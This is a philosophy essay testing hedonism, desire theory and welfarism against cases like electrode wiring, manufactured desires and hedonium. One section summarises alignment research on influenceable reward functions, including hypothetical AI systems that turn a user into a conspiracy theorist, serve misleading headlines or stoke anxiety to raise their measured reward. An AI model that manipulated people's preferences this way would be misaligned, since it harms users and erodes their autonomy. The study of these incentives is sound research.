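Heathwood's remedy, defended in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), is to count only genuine attraction as relevant to well-being. In one sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In another, they want what genuinely attracts them, what they look forward to with some enthusiasm. Someone who gives up a walk in the sunshine to comfort a depressed friend wants to make the visit in the first sense, but perhaps only the walk appeals to them.

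He has reasons for this that do not depend on the addict. A smoker who spends a month giving up cigarettes does, at every moment, what he is most disposed to do, which is not to smoke. A theory based on dispositions therefore implies that the smoker had a good month, though he would say it was miserable. Counting genuine attraction gives the right answer, since he was attracted to cigarettes all month.

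Heathwood suspects that Parfit's addict is merely disposed to take the drug, like Warren Quinn's imaginary man who turns on every radio he sees without caring whether it plays. If so, the injections do the addict no good. If the addict looks forward to them with real enthusiasm, Heathwood accepts that they are a benefit. The drug causes no harm and never runs out, so the case seems to him more like introducing a friend to a food they come to love. In his later guide he doubts that Parfit's story is possible, because the addict strongly wants the injection, notices it happening and goes on wanting it, yet is supposed to feel no pleasure.

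In the case of the people who want only to lie still, the remedy rules out a crude agent that merely disposes them to stay on the ground. Berridge's rats, which craved food without enjoying it more, suggest that it is possible to pursue something without enjoying it. But a capable agent trying to raise genuine attraction would make people love lying still. Heathwood thinks that someone who is genuinely attracted to a thing, and believes that it is happening, takes pleasure in it. If he is right, these people enjoy themselves enormously, and their case is very similar to the electrode case. Anyone who thought the people with electrodes were badly off has the same reason to think these people are.

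Heathwood would probably not retreat. In an example from the guide, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, and a "complacency pill" that will make you want them all. You can never go back to your old life, but far more of your desires will come true in the new one. Heathwood believes the new life would be better for you. He would still turn down the offer, and does not think this would be irrational, because he doubts that people must aim above all at their own good to be rational.

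That protects a person who has the choice. It does not help someone whose future is controlled by an agent instructed to make people as well off as possible, since on Heathwood's account the pill would do that. Heathwood could object to the instructions, or to what the agent did to carry them out, but he could not claim that the agent had made people worse off.

### Informed and freely formed desires

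The version of desire theory based on what a fully informed person would want handles well the case of someone who wants cherry pie without knowing that they have become allergic to cherries. It has well-known difficulties, though. James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he had a trained palate, but that giving him caviar now would not benefit him. A common response is to ask what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual, uninformed one. However, the informed version might feel only contempt for the actual person, and stipulating that it wants what is good for that person makes the definition circular.

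Information does little to protect people from the rewiring agent. They may go on wanting to lie still even after the agent tells them everything about the lives they have given up. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* makes the same point with John Rawls's example of a brilliant man who wants only to count blades of grass, since full information might not change his mind. Informed desires can also change. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* points out that there is nothing incoherent in a fully informed person changing their basic preferences. A defender could appeal only to the informed desires of the person before the operation, but would then need a reason to prefer the earlier person to the later one.

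A restriction to autonomous (freely formed) desires looks more promising, because it concerns where desires come from. People did not choose to want to lie still, and operating on their brains to make them want it is a very clear case of manipulation. If satisfying desires that come from manipulation does not benefit people, the agent gains nothing by instilling them, and people lose the benefits they would have had from their old desires.

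It is hard to say what makes a desire freely formed. Philosophers have discussed this mostly in connection with adaptive preferences, which people form when they cannot get what they originally wanted. Jon Elster's book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*, is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are not worth having. It seems wrong to say that a woman who stops wanting an education because nobody will let her have one is as well off as if she had got it. But a climber who loses the use of her legs and comes to love painting has also adapted, and it would be false and insulting to say that her love of painting doesn't count toward her well-being. Both women's desires changed in response to a loss they did not choose, so that alone cannot discredit a desire.

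A patient agent could also change people's desires without surgery. It could choose what they read and whom they meet, and each small step might look like ordinary persuasion. It could even ask permission, as the billionaire does. A theory that discounts every desire with outside causes would discount nearly all desires, including those that come from parents and teachers. If it discounts only desires with illegitimate causes, it needs an account of legitimacy, and people's being glad of the result is not enough to make a cause legitimate.

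*The Desire Machine* considers a related remedy, on which a change of desires is acceptable only if it makes a person's existing desires more coherent. Sudden surgery fails this test, but so does growing up, since an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's. The remedy also shows at most that people should not have the operation, and leaves in place the conclusion that they are better off afterwards.

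### When a new desire and its satisfaction cancel out

Another response denies that creating a desire and then satisfying it does any good. Peter Singer once compared creating a desire to entering a debt in a ledger, so that satisfying the desire only clears the debt. Christoph Fehige defends a view of this kind, which he calls antifrustrationism. On this view, it matters that people don't have frustrated desires, but extra satisfied desires add nothing.

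This gives the right answer about Parfit's addict. The morning cravings and their satisfaction add up to zero, the frustrated wish not to be an addict remains, and a year on the drug scores 365 × (5 − 2) = 1,095 if the 5 a day from ordinary desires still counts. But if new desires never add anything, most of that 5 should not count either, since we acquired nearly all our desires at some point. Applied consistently, the view counts only frustrations. It also implies that introducing a friend to a food they come to love does not benefit them, which Heathwood would find hard to believe.

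The consistent view has a strange implication for the people who want only to lie still. Suppose that before the operation a person had 100 fulfilled desires and 10 frustrated ones, all equally strong. The view counts only frustrations, so that life scores −10. After the operation the person has one desire, which is fulfilled, so the life scores 0, the highest possible score. The agent therefore can't raise the score by adding desires, but it can still do so by removing them.

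One could prevent this by treating the abandoned desires as still frustrated. The rewired person then has 110 unfulfilled desires, and the operation looks as bad as it should. But *The Desire Machine* shows that if we judge every change by the desires people had before it, nearly all change becomes a mistake, including a child's loss of the wish to be an astronaut. Judging changes by the desires people end up with avoids this result but favours desires that are easy to satisfy. If acquiring a taste for woodworking is better than acquiring a longing to go to Mars because woodworking is more feasible, then wanting what is already the case is better still.

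### Desires that fit their objects

*The Desire Machine* ends by giving up part of desire theory. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and belief is fitting when it is true. On the paper's account, desire is fitting when its object is desirable, and a fulfilled desire benefits a person more the more fitting it is. A life of complacency and inaction is not desirable, so people who want only to lie still gain little from doing so. What is fitting can differ between individuals. Dog food, for example, is desirable from a dog's point of view but not from ours.

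Of these remedies, this one gives the most direct reason to think that the rewired people are badly off. But it appeals to a standard that does not depend on what people want, and a pure desire theory has no such standard. A desire theorist who adopts this remedy has accepted that the pure theory is false and moved towards a hybrid of desire theory and objective list theory.

Even then, manufactured desires would remain possible. An agent could look for fitting desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a passion for the sunrise, and give them to everyone. Most people would find this less horrifying than a world of people lying still, but the agent would still be choosing people's desires for its own convenience.

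### The experience machine again

Manufactured desires also weaken the desire theorist's answer to Nozick. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the experience machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is one for desire theory too. One of their two objections closely resembles the familiar objection to hedonism, and the other concerns whether someone who accepts desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in.

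Desire theory, at least in its summative form, also seems to give people reason to enter the experience machine. Most people's desires are about the real world, and those desires often go unsatisfied. Someone who came to want only the machine's experiences, and wanted them very strongly, could have everything they wanted by plugging in. If satisfied desires are what make a life good, people have reason to acquire this desire and then enter the machine. Bramble also questions the conventional view that the machine refutes hedonism but not desire theory.

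Desire theorists can block the argument if they judge the change by what the person wanted before it, which was real friends and real achievements. But by that standard, almost any change of desires is a mistake. So the reply that people in the machine do not get what they want is only as strong as the theorist's account of which changes of desire are good for people.

### A formal model of changing desires

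Computer scientists face a version of the same problem when they train a system to satisfy its users and the system can influence what satisfies them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe it with a modified Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. An ordinary Markov decision process has four parts:

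- a set of states, *S*;
- a set of actions, *A*;
- a rule *T* giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and action;
- a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each step.

Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of "cognitive states". Each cognitive state θ includes whatever affects how a person evaluates things, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function, *R*_θ. The rule *T* now gives the probability of the person's next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world, so the system's actions can change the function that measures its success. When no single way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

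In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he stays as he is or returns to his old self. At each step, Bob's original reward function gives 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. The reward function he has as a conspiracy theorist gives −100 if the system does nothing and 100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Over ten steps, the totals are as follows.

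| What the system does | Scored by Bob's original function | Scored by the conspiracy theorist's function | Each step scored by the function Bob has at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories every time | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the first step scores −100, because Bob still objects, and the other nine score 100 each. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him. It would leave him alone if it planned for only two steps, since converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20. With three steps the scores are 100 and 30, so it converts him.

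Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the change would raise a person's long-run average reward above any level possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. This is the summative theorist's problem in mathematical form, since Parfit's drug raises the daily average in the same way.

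### Eight notions of alignment

Shortening the system's planning horizon does not reliably help, because some kinds of influence increase reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight notions of alignment, each specifying what a system should maximize for someone whose reward function can change.

| Notion | How it scores what the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the function the person has at each step | Converts Bob |
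| Final reward | By the function the person ends up with | Converts Bob even when there is only one step |
| Initial reward | By the function the person starts with | Can lock people into their first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | By the functions the person would have had without the system | Cannot improve on how people would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how the person's functions change | Often allows only inaction |
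| Myopic reward | By the current function, for the next step only | Still allows harmful influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | By one function that someone has picked as correct | Somebody has to do the picking |
| ParetoUD | By every function the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Under initial reward, a system gains nothing by giving Bob new preferences, because it is rewarded for satisfying the ones he started with. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he begins to recover.

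The system may also need to change a person to give them what they first wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he will hate the life once he has it. A system that optimizes his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable. A system that optimizes natural shifts reward does the same, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system. Optimizing privileged reward has the same result if someone picks Derek's ambition as the privileged function.

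Myopic reward fails in a simpler case, where a misleading headline gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that considers only the next step chooses the headline whenever it still has the user's trust. It would also keep showing Bob conspiracy theories if he already believed them.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the notions that still permit influence. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every reward function the person could come to have must score the system's behaviour at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy scores higher on one function without scoring lower on another. Bob's original function gives conspiracy theories −100 and doing nothing 10, so the system leaves him alone. But the rule would also stop the system from helping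 a real conspiracy theorist change his mind if his present reward function scored the help below doing nothing.

ParetoUD's protection is also incomplete. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one short of his target. A system that follows ParetoUD will make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. By his original function, his score rises from −1 to 0, but the anxious Charlie scores his own situation at −5. The policy still passes because even the anxious Charlie thinks two units are better than one. Carroll and colleagues find this case hard to assess, but it suggests that a change can be for the worse even if every possible self agrees to it.

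### Why perfect knowledge does not solve the problem

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system has complete information about which reward functions a person could have and how each action would change them. Better data about Bob would therefore not settle whether the system should go by the Bob who hates conspiracy theories or the Bob who loves them.

They add a second case. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want, but once she has energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The actions, probabilities and rewards are the same as in Bob's case, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone but may nudge Diana. If they are right, no rule that depends only on the reward functions and how they change can be correct in both cases, because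 it has to treat the two alike.

The obvious reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues agree that the argument depends partly on such omissions, but think it would be very hard to include everything relevant in practice. The reply also raises a further problem for desire theory. On a pure desire theory, such facts can matter only through what people want, and the model already includes what each Bob and each Diana wants. If the facts matter independently, the theory needs a standard outside desire, as it did with fitting desires.

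One could reject the judgement about Diana, since she asked to be left alone and nudging her may be paternalistic. Someone who would leave both Bob and Diana alone does not need to distinguish the cases. One could also doubt that the numbers are comparable, because adding the original Bob's −100 to the later Bob's 100 assumes that the two selves use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues remain neutral on that assumption. Without it, the case for converting Bob fails, but so does any other verdict that depends on summing satisfaction across a change of preferences.

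The model's reward functions are whatever a learning method extracts from a person's feedback, so the model is better evidence about ways of training AI than about desire theory. The functions may reflect cravings, moods and mistakes that few desire theorists would count, and some failures, such as flattery learned from user ratings, may occur because the feedback is a poor measure of what people want. The Bob and Diana cases are more troubling for the theory, since they would still be a problem even if every reward measured a genuine desire.

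### Limits on changing people's preferences

One practical response is to limit how far a system may shift people's preferences, without deciding which preferences are best. In 2022 Carroll and others proposed estimating how a recommender system changes its users' preferences and penalizing those changes, using simulated users. The constrained notion in the table is stricter and forbids the system from altering the natural course of someone's preferences at all.

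Such limits would stop the agent that makes people want to lie still, but they require a baseline of what people would have come to want without the system. That baseline is difficult to establish when the system is part of everyday life. It may also be bad, since people left to themselves can become addicted or hateful. And some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to change people.

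A limit of this kind does not answer the objection to desire theory either. If the rewired people are better off, the limit forbids something good for them, and its defenders need a reason that does not depend on those people's well-being. If they are not better off, desire theorists have to explain why, and a rule about what systems may do cannot explain it.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A system that followed them would gain nothing by rewriting one user's desires, because those desires would not set the standard. It might still gain by influencing what people were willing to agree to. Carroll and colleagues expected in 2024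 that their model would extend to the changing preferences of a whole society. If it does, the agreement would again raise the question of whether to count people's preferences from before the influence or after it.

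## The view that well-being is not all that matters

Someone horrified by the electrode world might think that the people in it are as well off as hedonists or desire theorists would say, but that the outcome is still bad. They can then keep the theory of well-being and reject part of the second premise. They would deny either that only well-being makes outcomes better or worse, or that we should simply add it up across beings.

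Welfarism is hard to give up. Bramble points out in *Welfarism* that many people feel nothing could be good or bad in a universe without sentient beings. And most obviously good things, such as health and peace, seem good because they make somebody's life better.

### The sadists

Suppose 2,000 sadists delight in the torture of a single victim. The victim's suffering counts as −1,000 and each sadist's pleasure as +1. The total is +1,000, so a hedonist who adds up well-being must call the torture an improvement. To get this result, the hedonist has to claim both that the sadists benefit from their pleasure and that their benefit makes the outcome better.

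Denying that the sadists benefit means giving up hedonism. It also implies, oddly, that an enemy could not make a sadist worse off by taking away the sadistic pleasure. It seems more natural to say that the sadists do benefit, but that we have no reason to want them to benefit in this way. On this view, their gains count for nothing, and the outcome scores −1,000.

Bramble distinguishes "pure" from "impure" welfarism. For a pure welfarist, the value of an outcome depends only on how well off each being is. An impure welfarist may also consider what kind of well-being it is, who has how much and whether they deserve it. W. D. Ross supported the idea of desert with two imaginary worlds that contain the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought that very few people would hesitate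 to call the first world better. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives* gives another example: if you could give an extra happy day to either Gandhi or Hitler, you probably wouldn't be indifferent.

Pure welfarists usually reply that we are confusing the pleasure with the character of the person who feels it. We can separate the two by imagining a universe that contains only a sadist, whose only joy is the false belief that other people are in torment. Taking that joy away would hardly improve the universe. This is a good reply, but it may not go far enough, because many people would still think it an improvement to replace the sadist's pleasure with an equal amount of harmless pleasure. A pure welfarist cannot agree.

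### Wired people who are faring well

We can also grant that people wired for constant pleasure benefit from it, but deny that this makes the world better than it was. We can't give the same reason as for the sadists, whose pleasure is suspect because they take it in someone's suffering. The wired people harm nobody and have done nothing to deserve less. The critic has to say instead that the world has lost something, such as truth, dignity or achievement, whose value doesn't depend on its being good for anyone.

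One way to tell this complaint from an objection to hedonism is to ask for whose sake someone makes it. Suppose a parent would rather have a child who struggles towards some great work than one who is slightly happier in comfort. If the parent wants this for the child's sake, the parent thinks achievement is part of well-being, so the parent is not a hedonist. If the parent only thinks the world would be better if it contained the work, hedonism about the child's good may still be true. Stevenson's contrast between doing well and having a life that goes well does not capture this difference, because both are about the person.

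Some cases suggest there are values of this second kind. In one from *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, the last sentient being on Earth is dying and could set off a device that would destroy all the remaining plants. No sentient life will ever evolve again, so this would harm nobody, yet many people think it would be wrong. Utilitarians answer that we are really reacting to the callousness of someone who would want to do it. Bramble imagines a generation that unanimously decides to be the last, although its descendants would have been well off. The decision seems very bad, but it is hard to say for whom, since the living get what they want and the descendants never exist. If the wired people have no children and want none, their world resembles that of Bramble's last generation.

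The difficulty is that this view may recommend making some people worse off for the sake of a value that does nobody any good. Simon Keller, whom Bramble quotes, thinks non-welfarists should hesitate when it does. Suppose wiring raises the well-being of each of *n* people by *g*, and the lost truth and achievement were worth *V* to the world. The wired world is worse only if *V* is greater than *ng*. With eight billion people and an enormous gain for each, *V* would have to be vast, and anyone who thinks it is that large should also be willing to unplug eight billion blissful people for something that benefits none of them. Most non-welfarists are more moderate, and in a forest fire they would save people before trees. If they give truth and achievement similarly moderate weight, they would have to accept the electrode world if its inhabitants really are so well off.

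A critic could say that each person's loss of dignity matters more than that person's gain in pleasure, so that *V* grows with the population. The total loss would then outweigh the total gain however many people there are. But the critic may then be tempted to say that people are worse off without their dignity, which is an objection to hedonism rather than to welfarism. Denying welfarism therefore explains why we might regret the electrode world better than it justifies calling that world a disaster.

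### Pleasure without happy lives

The universe full of tiny pleased minds raises a different problem, which depends mostly on the number of beings. EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word "hedonium" to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. But utilitarians who hope for a huge and happy future usually picture a great many happy lives, perhaps simulated, in which people make friends and carry out plans.

At present, the two occur together, because only creatures with lives feel pleasure. A more advanced technology could separate them. It could simulate the moment when someone accepts a marriage proposal and run it on a loop, leaving out the relationship. It might also leave out company to save resources. A group of 1,000 people who all know one another contains 499,500 pairs, and each person needs some mental picture of the other 999, while a solitary Robinson Crusoe needs to represent only trees and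 rocks. The most efficient source of pleasure might even be a butterfly's delight in one marigold, copied as often as resources allow.

Some critics of utilitarianism conclude that pleasure was never what fundamentally mattered, and they compare it to gross domestic product (GDP). Suppose someone thinks that GDP is what ultimately matters, and a critic describes a country where GDP soars while people's lives get worse. Replying that no such country will ever exist doesn't help. Anyone who agrees that GDP would not be worth raising there cares about it only insofar as it accompanies something else. Similarly, defenders of pleasure may say that only a being with memories, plans and a sense of its own past could be conscious enough to feel pleasure. They may be right, but if they would reject the butterfly universe were it possible, then a large total of pleasure is not what they fundamentally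 care about.

Comparing pleasure with GDP is slightly unfair. GDP is useful only as a means, so it stops mattering once it no longer makes lives better. Pleasure might be good in itself without being the only thing that is. The argument therefore counts against the claim that the total amount of pleasure is all that matters, but leaves open whether pleasure is one of the things that matter.

### Hedonism or adding up

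People can recoil from the butterfly universe and still think that each butterfly in it is having as good a moment as a butterfly can have. So the argument does not refute hedonism about well-being on its own, but is aimed at hedonism combined with the claim that the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure, no matter whose it is.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps separate the two. You are a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels faint pleasure for as long as you like. If a human year scores 100 and an oyster year 0.01, the human life scores 8,000, and the oyster life overtakes it after 800,000 years. Someone who would refuse the oyster life at any length rejects Bentham's hedonism, because the choice concerns only one being's good. But those 800,000 years could instead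 be divided among 10,000 oysters that live for eighty years each. Someone who accepts Bentham's verdict about the single long life might still deny that any number of short-lived oysters could outweigh one human being, because they object to adding well-being across beings.

In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell distinguishes two reasons a utilitarian might have for relieving Bob's pain. On the view Chappell calls utility fundamentalism, pain is something the universe should contain less of, and Bob matters only as the place where it occurs. For a welfarist, Bob's pain is bad because it is bad for Bob. If both became convinced that some pain was good for Bob, the utility fundamentalist would still try to remove it, but the welfarist would no longer see the pain itself as a reason to do so.

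Chappell finds utility fundamentalism perverse, and many people who dislike the pleasure-filled universe probably have something like it in mind. But rejecting it does not remove the problem, because if every butterfly is a separate subject, its pleasure is good for someone and the welfarist has to count it. Chappell also thinks that we should value each person's welfare separately, so that a choice between two equally needy poison victims should leave us torn rather than indifferent. This is compatible with adding up welfare. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that only someone who thinks five people's torture is five times as bad as one person's fully respects them as individuals. By the same reasoning, a trillion pleased butterflies would be a trillion separate goods.

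Chappell's account of death gives a little more protection to the humans whom the machine breaks up for material, because it holds that death thwarts people's plans and projects as well as preventing future pleasure. (G. A. Cohen's defence of existing value goes further, but it concerns how we should respond to valuable things.) But however large a penalty we attach to ending eight billion lives, enough tiny minds will still outweigh it if we go on adding.

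### Accepting the universe, or requiring a life

Some hedonists accept the pleasure-filled universe, and say that if humans turn out to be an inefficient way of producing what matters, our attachment to them is mistaken. Others expect this universe to look better than its critics fear, because the greatest pleasures may need large, complex minds. If pleasure grew with the 1.5th power of a mind's computing resources, one mind with 100 units would feel 1,000 units of pleasure, while 100 minds with one unit each would feel only 100 in total. The machine would then build a few large minds rather than many small ones like those of butterflies. As with the GDP comparison, anyone reassured by this should ask what they would think if pleasure did not grow in that way.

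A hedonist could also say that pleasure counts only if it is part of something like a life. This rules out the loop and the butterfly, but the hedonist then has to explain why being part of a life matters. If the answer is that lives contain relationships or successful plans, then these seem to matter too, and pleasure is no longer the only good. An objective list theorist has less trouble, since knowledge is plausibly valuable only in certain kinds of being.

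The requirement may also exclude too much. If only beings with beliefs and desires qualify, the pleasures of some animals won't count. The requirement would presumably apply to pain too, yet very few people would think it harmless to create a trillion isolated moments of agony. Someone could apply it to pleasure alone, but would then need a reason for treating pleasure and pain differently.

A hedonist can put the requirement in the theory of well-being or in the account of what makes the universe valuable. The first option implies that a butterfly's pleasure does the butterfly no good, which is hard to believe. On the second, the pleasure is good for the butterfly but adds little to the value of the universe, so the theory of well-being doesn't change. Impure welfarism allows the second option, but the total value then no longer depends only on how well off everyone is.

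### Other ways of comparing populations

Suppose one world has 10 billion people at a welfare level of 100, and another has a million billion tiny minds at 0.01. The totals are 1 trillion and 10 trillion, so anyone who goes by the total must prefer the world of tiny minds. Derek Parfit called a closely related result the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, reports that some philosophers accept it because they think we underestimate lives that are barely worth living. This reasoning is more persuasive for human lives with few joys than for minds that feel only a faint pleasure.

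Ranking worlds by average well-being favours the humans, by 100 to 0.01. But as Bramble notes, it also implies that a very happy world is worse than a world with only one person, if that person is slightly better off than everyone in the first. A machine that followed this rule might keep only one ecstatic mind.

What Bramble calls narrow welfarism rules out the tiny minds more directly. On its pure form, one world can be better than another only by being better for someone who exists in both. Converting humanity into hedonium is worse for the humans and better for nobody, since the new minds would not otherwise have existed. Unfortunately, the same rule makes it hard to explain why preventing climate change would be good, because a serious effort to prevent it would change who is born. It also produces circles. Take three worlds with two people each:

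| World | Adam | Bill | Cassie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | – |
| B | – | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | – | 2 |

B is better than A for Bill, C is better than B for Cassie, and A is better than C for Adam, so each world is worse than one of the others.

Another possibility is that copies are worth less than originals. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether living the same conscious life *N* times is worth *N* times as much as living it once, or only about as much. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that almost every existing theory of population ethics implies that we should create a monoculture by endlessly copying whichever life or experience yields the most value for the resources it uses. He proposes an alternative in Forethought's *The Saturation View*, on which each additional life adds less value when many similar ones exist. For example, if the first life adds 100 and every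 copy adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 200, however many copies the machine makes.

This view handles identical butterflies well, but a clever machine could vary them. It also has trouble with suffering. As Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains, if repeated suffering saturates too, a billion tortured people could count the same as a trillion. If it does not, tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every decision, which is one of the problems MacAskill wanted to avoid. Strangely, the value of a new life would also depend on whether ancient Egyptians or distant aliens had lived similar lives, though the effect would be small unless very many of them had.

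### How a theory of one person's good survives

None of these proposals concerns how well each being is faring. The millionth copy of a happy life is as good for the person living it as the first. A hedonist can therefore refuse to fill the universe with copies without revising hedonism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. For example, someone could hold a very elitist view of what is good for people and still think it wrong to interfere with people's choices.

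This defence requires that "good for someone" mean something different from "good". G. E. Moore denied that it does, arguing that when I call pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my getting it is good. If he were right, nobody could grant that the wired people's pleasure is good for them and then deny that it makes the world better. But Moore assumes that "good" is the only evaluative notion we need, which is the point in dispute. The sadists are a reason to doubt this, since it makes sense to say that their pleasure benefits them but that the world would be no better if they had it.

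The defence does not help against objections that rest on judgements about well-being, such as the judgement that Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly, or that Parfit's drug does the addict no good. A hedonist or desire theorist who wants to resist these judgements has to argue about well-being itself.

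## The view that maximizing is the wrong response to what is good

Someone can accept a theory of well-being, agree that only well-being makes outcomes better, and still think the machine was wrong to produce as much of it as it could. Their objection may be about value, that some good things should be respected or cared for, and that an agent who only tries to produce more of them has misunderstood them. Or it may be about method, that agents who try to bring about the most good often bring about less than they would by living some other way. The objection about method might not apply to a machine that never miscalculated, but the one about value still could.

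### Promoting and honouring

Philip Pettit, a philosopher who defends consequentialism (the view that the right action is the one that best promotes what is good), illustrates the claim about value by supposing that the study of history is the greatest good. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Consequentialism by Philip Pettit* (2009), someone who wants to promote this good should do whatever leads to the most historical study, whereas someone who wants to honour it should be a historian. Usually both aims call for the same action, but a gifted fundraiser who could pay for ten historians would promote historical study more by raising money than by being a historian.

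*Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (Pettit 2000) gives an example from the history of pacifism. Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, the Quakers because they would not take part in violence and Russell because he wanted there to be less of it. They disagreed about the Second World War, because a person who wants as little violence as possible may have to fight.

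Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, sets out an argument from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). People who value friendship have some reason to make new friends and to help others make them, but "first and foremost" they have reason to be good friends, which involves being loyal, looking after their friends' interests and spending time with them. If someone betrayed a friend to make several new ones, we would not say that this showed how much they valued friendship. Scanlon concludes that bringing value about and keeping it in existence are not the only ways to respond to it.

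Scanlon argues more broadly that understanding a thing's value often means knowing how to value it, as well as how valuable it is. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, agrees but doubts Scanlon's further claim that for a thing to be valuable just is for there to be good reasons to respond to it in certain ways. It seems to Adams that the reasons for responding to friendship, for example, may be good ones because friendship is valuable. The case against maximizing does not depend on which of them is right.

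Scanlon makes one exception that is important for the disaster cases. He finds it plausible that pleasure calls only for promotion and pain only for prevention. If so, trying to produce more pleasure does not show a misunderstanding of it, even when a machine does it. An objection to the electrodes along Scanlon's lines must therefore concern something else, such as the people who receive them.

Hurka describes, without endorsing, one form this objection could take. On this view, every value gives us a reason to promote it and a separate, stronger reason not to destroy it. Knowledge gives us some reason to share useful information and a stronger reason not to lie. Free choice gives us some reason to offer people more options and a stronger reason not to take options away by coercing them. A machine that wires people up without asking takes away nearly all their options and most of what they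 know. Wiring them up can therefore be wrong even if they are better off, and even if it increases freedom somewhere else. The view also explains what is wrong with instilling a desire to lie still in someone who will be glad of it later.

This explanation depends on the people being unwilling. If everyone asked for the electrodes after careful thought, respect for free choice would count in favour of supplying them. Many people would still think the resulting world was a disaster, and that reaction cannot come from a concern for free choice.

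### Objections to honouring

Critics of consequentialism often point out that it could require terrible acts, such as torturing one person to stop a terrorist attack. Pettit replies that those who honour values also have to accept terrible things, since they will let many people die to avoid torturing one. He also thinks that promoting is the simpler response. People who believe in honouring usually think that we should promote some goods, such as prosperity, and honour others, such as loyalty, so they have to explain the difference. Scanlon's exception for pleasure is an example.

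Pettit's argument in the 2000 paper is harder to answer. To judge an action right is to have a reason to prefer that it happen. So if I think anyone in my situation ought to refrain from violence, I have a reason to prefer that each person refrain. Suppose I can stop five people from committing violent acts only by committing one myself. My own judgement then seems to give me more reason to commit it than to refrain.

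Someone who believes in honouring can reply that "right" works like "prudent". Your investment may be prudent for you without giving me any reason to want you to make it, and your refraining from violence may be right for you in the same way. Pettit allows this reply but thinks it has a serious drawback, because an action's being right would then give only the person who does it a reason to want it done. We usually expect moral judgements to give other people reasons too. If it would be right for a machine to leave humanity alone, the rest of us presumably have a reason to want it to.

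Pettit has also argued that appreciation, another rival to promotion, is not a proper response to value. He holds that responding to a value in a certain way should be the same as responding in that way to the response itself. Appreciation fails this formal test because appreciating a painting is different from appreciating people's appreciation of it. McAleer (2008) accepts this but argues that promotion fails too, so the test gives no reason to prefer promotion. For example, someone who promotes the promotion of happiness might recruit many enthusiastic helpers who make nobody happier.

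### Whether a promoting view can explain friendship

Hurka thinks Scanlon's example fails because a person who only ever promotes value can have the right attitude to friends, given three assumptions. First, friendship consists largely in caring about the good and bad things in a friend's life, such as their happiness. Second, these things have agent-relative value, which means that a friend's happiness counts for more from my point of view than a stranger's, because of our shared history. Third, caring about something good is always worth less than the good thing itself.

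Suppose that, from Ann's point of view, the happiness of her friend Ben counts three times as much as a stranger's, and that caring about something is worth a quarter of its value. If Ann betrays Ben and reduces his happiness by 10 units, she loses 30 from her point of view, plus 7.5 for her own lost concern. A new friendship between strangers, in which one of them comes to care about 10 units of the other's happiness, is worth only 2.5 to her. The betrayal would be worthwhile only if it brought about more than 15 such friendships. Hurka adds that a promoting view can also include independent rules against lying and cheating, and that breaking them can count as worse when the victim is a friend.

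This is a good reply to Scanlon's argument, but it gives people little protection from a powerful machine. As Hurka says, the priority a person gives to existing friends is not absolute. A machine could easily create 16 friendships, or 16 billion. The machine may also have no friends and no shared history with anyone. All friendships would then count equally from its point of view, and it should replace existing ones whenever it can create slightly better ones, unless the independent rules forbid it.

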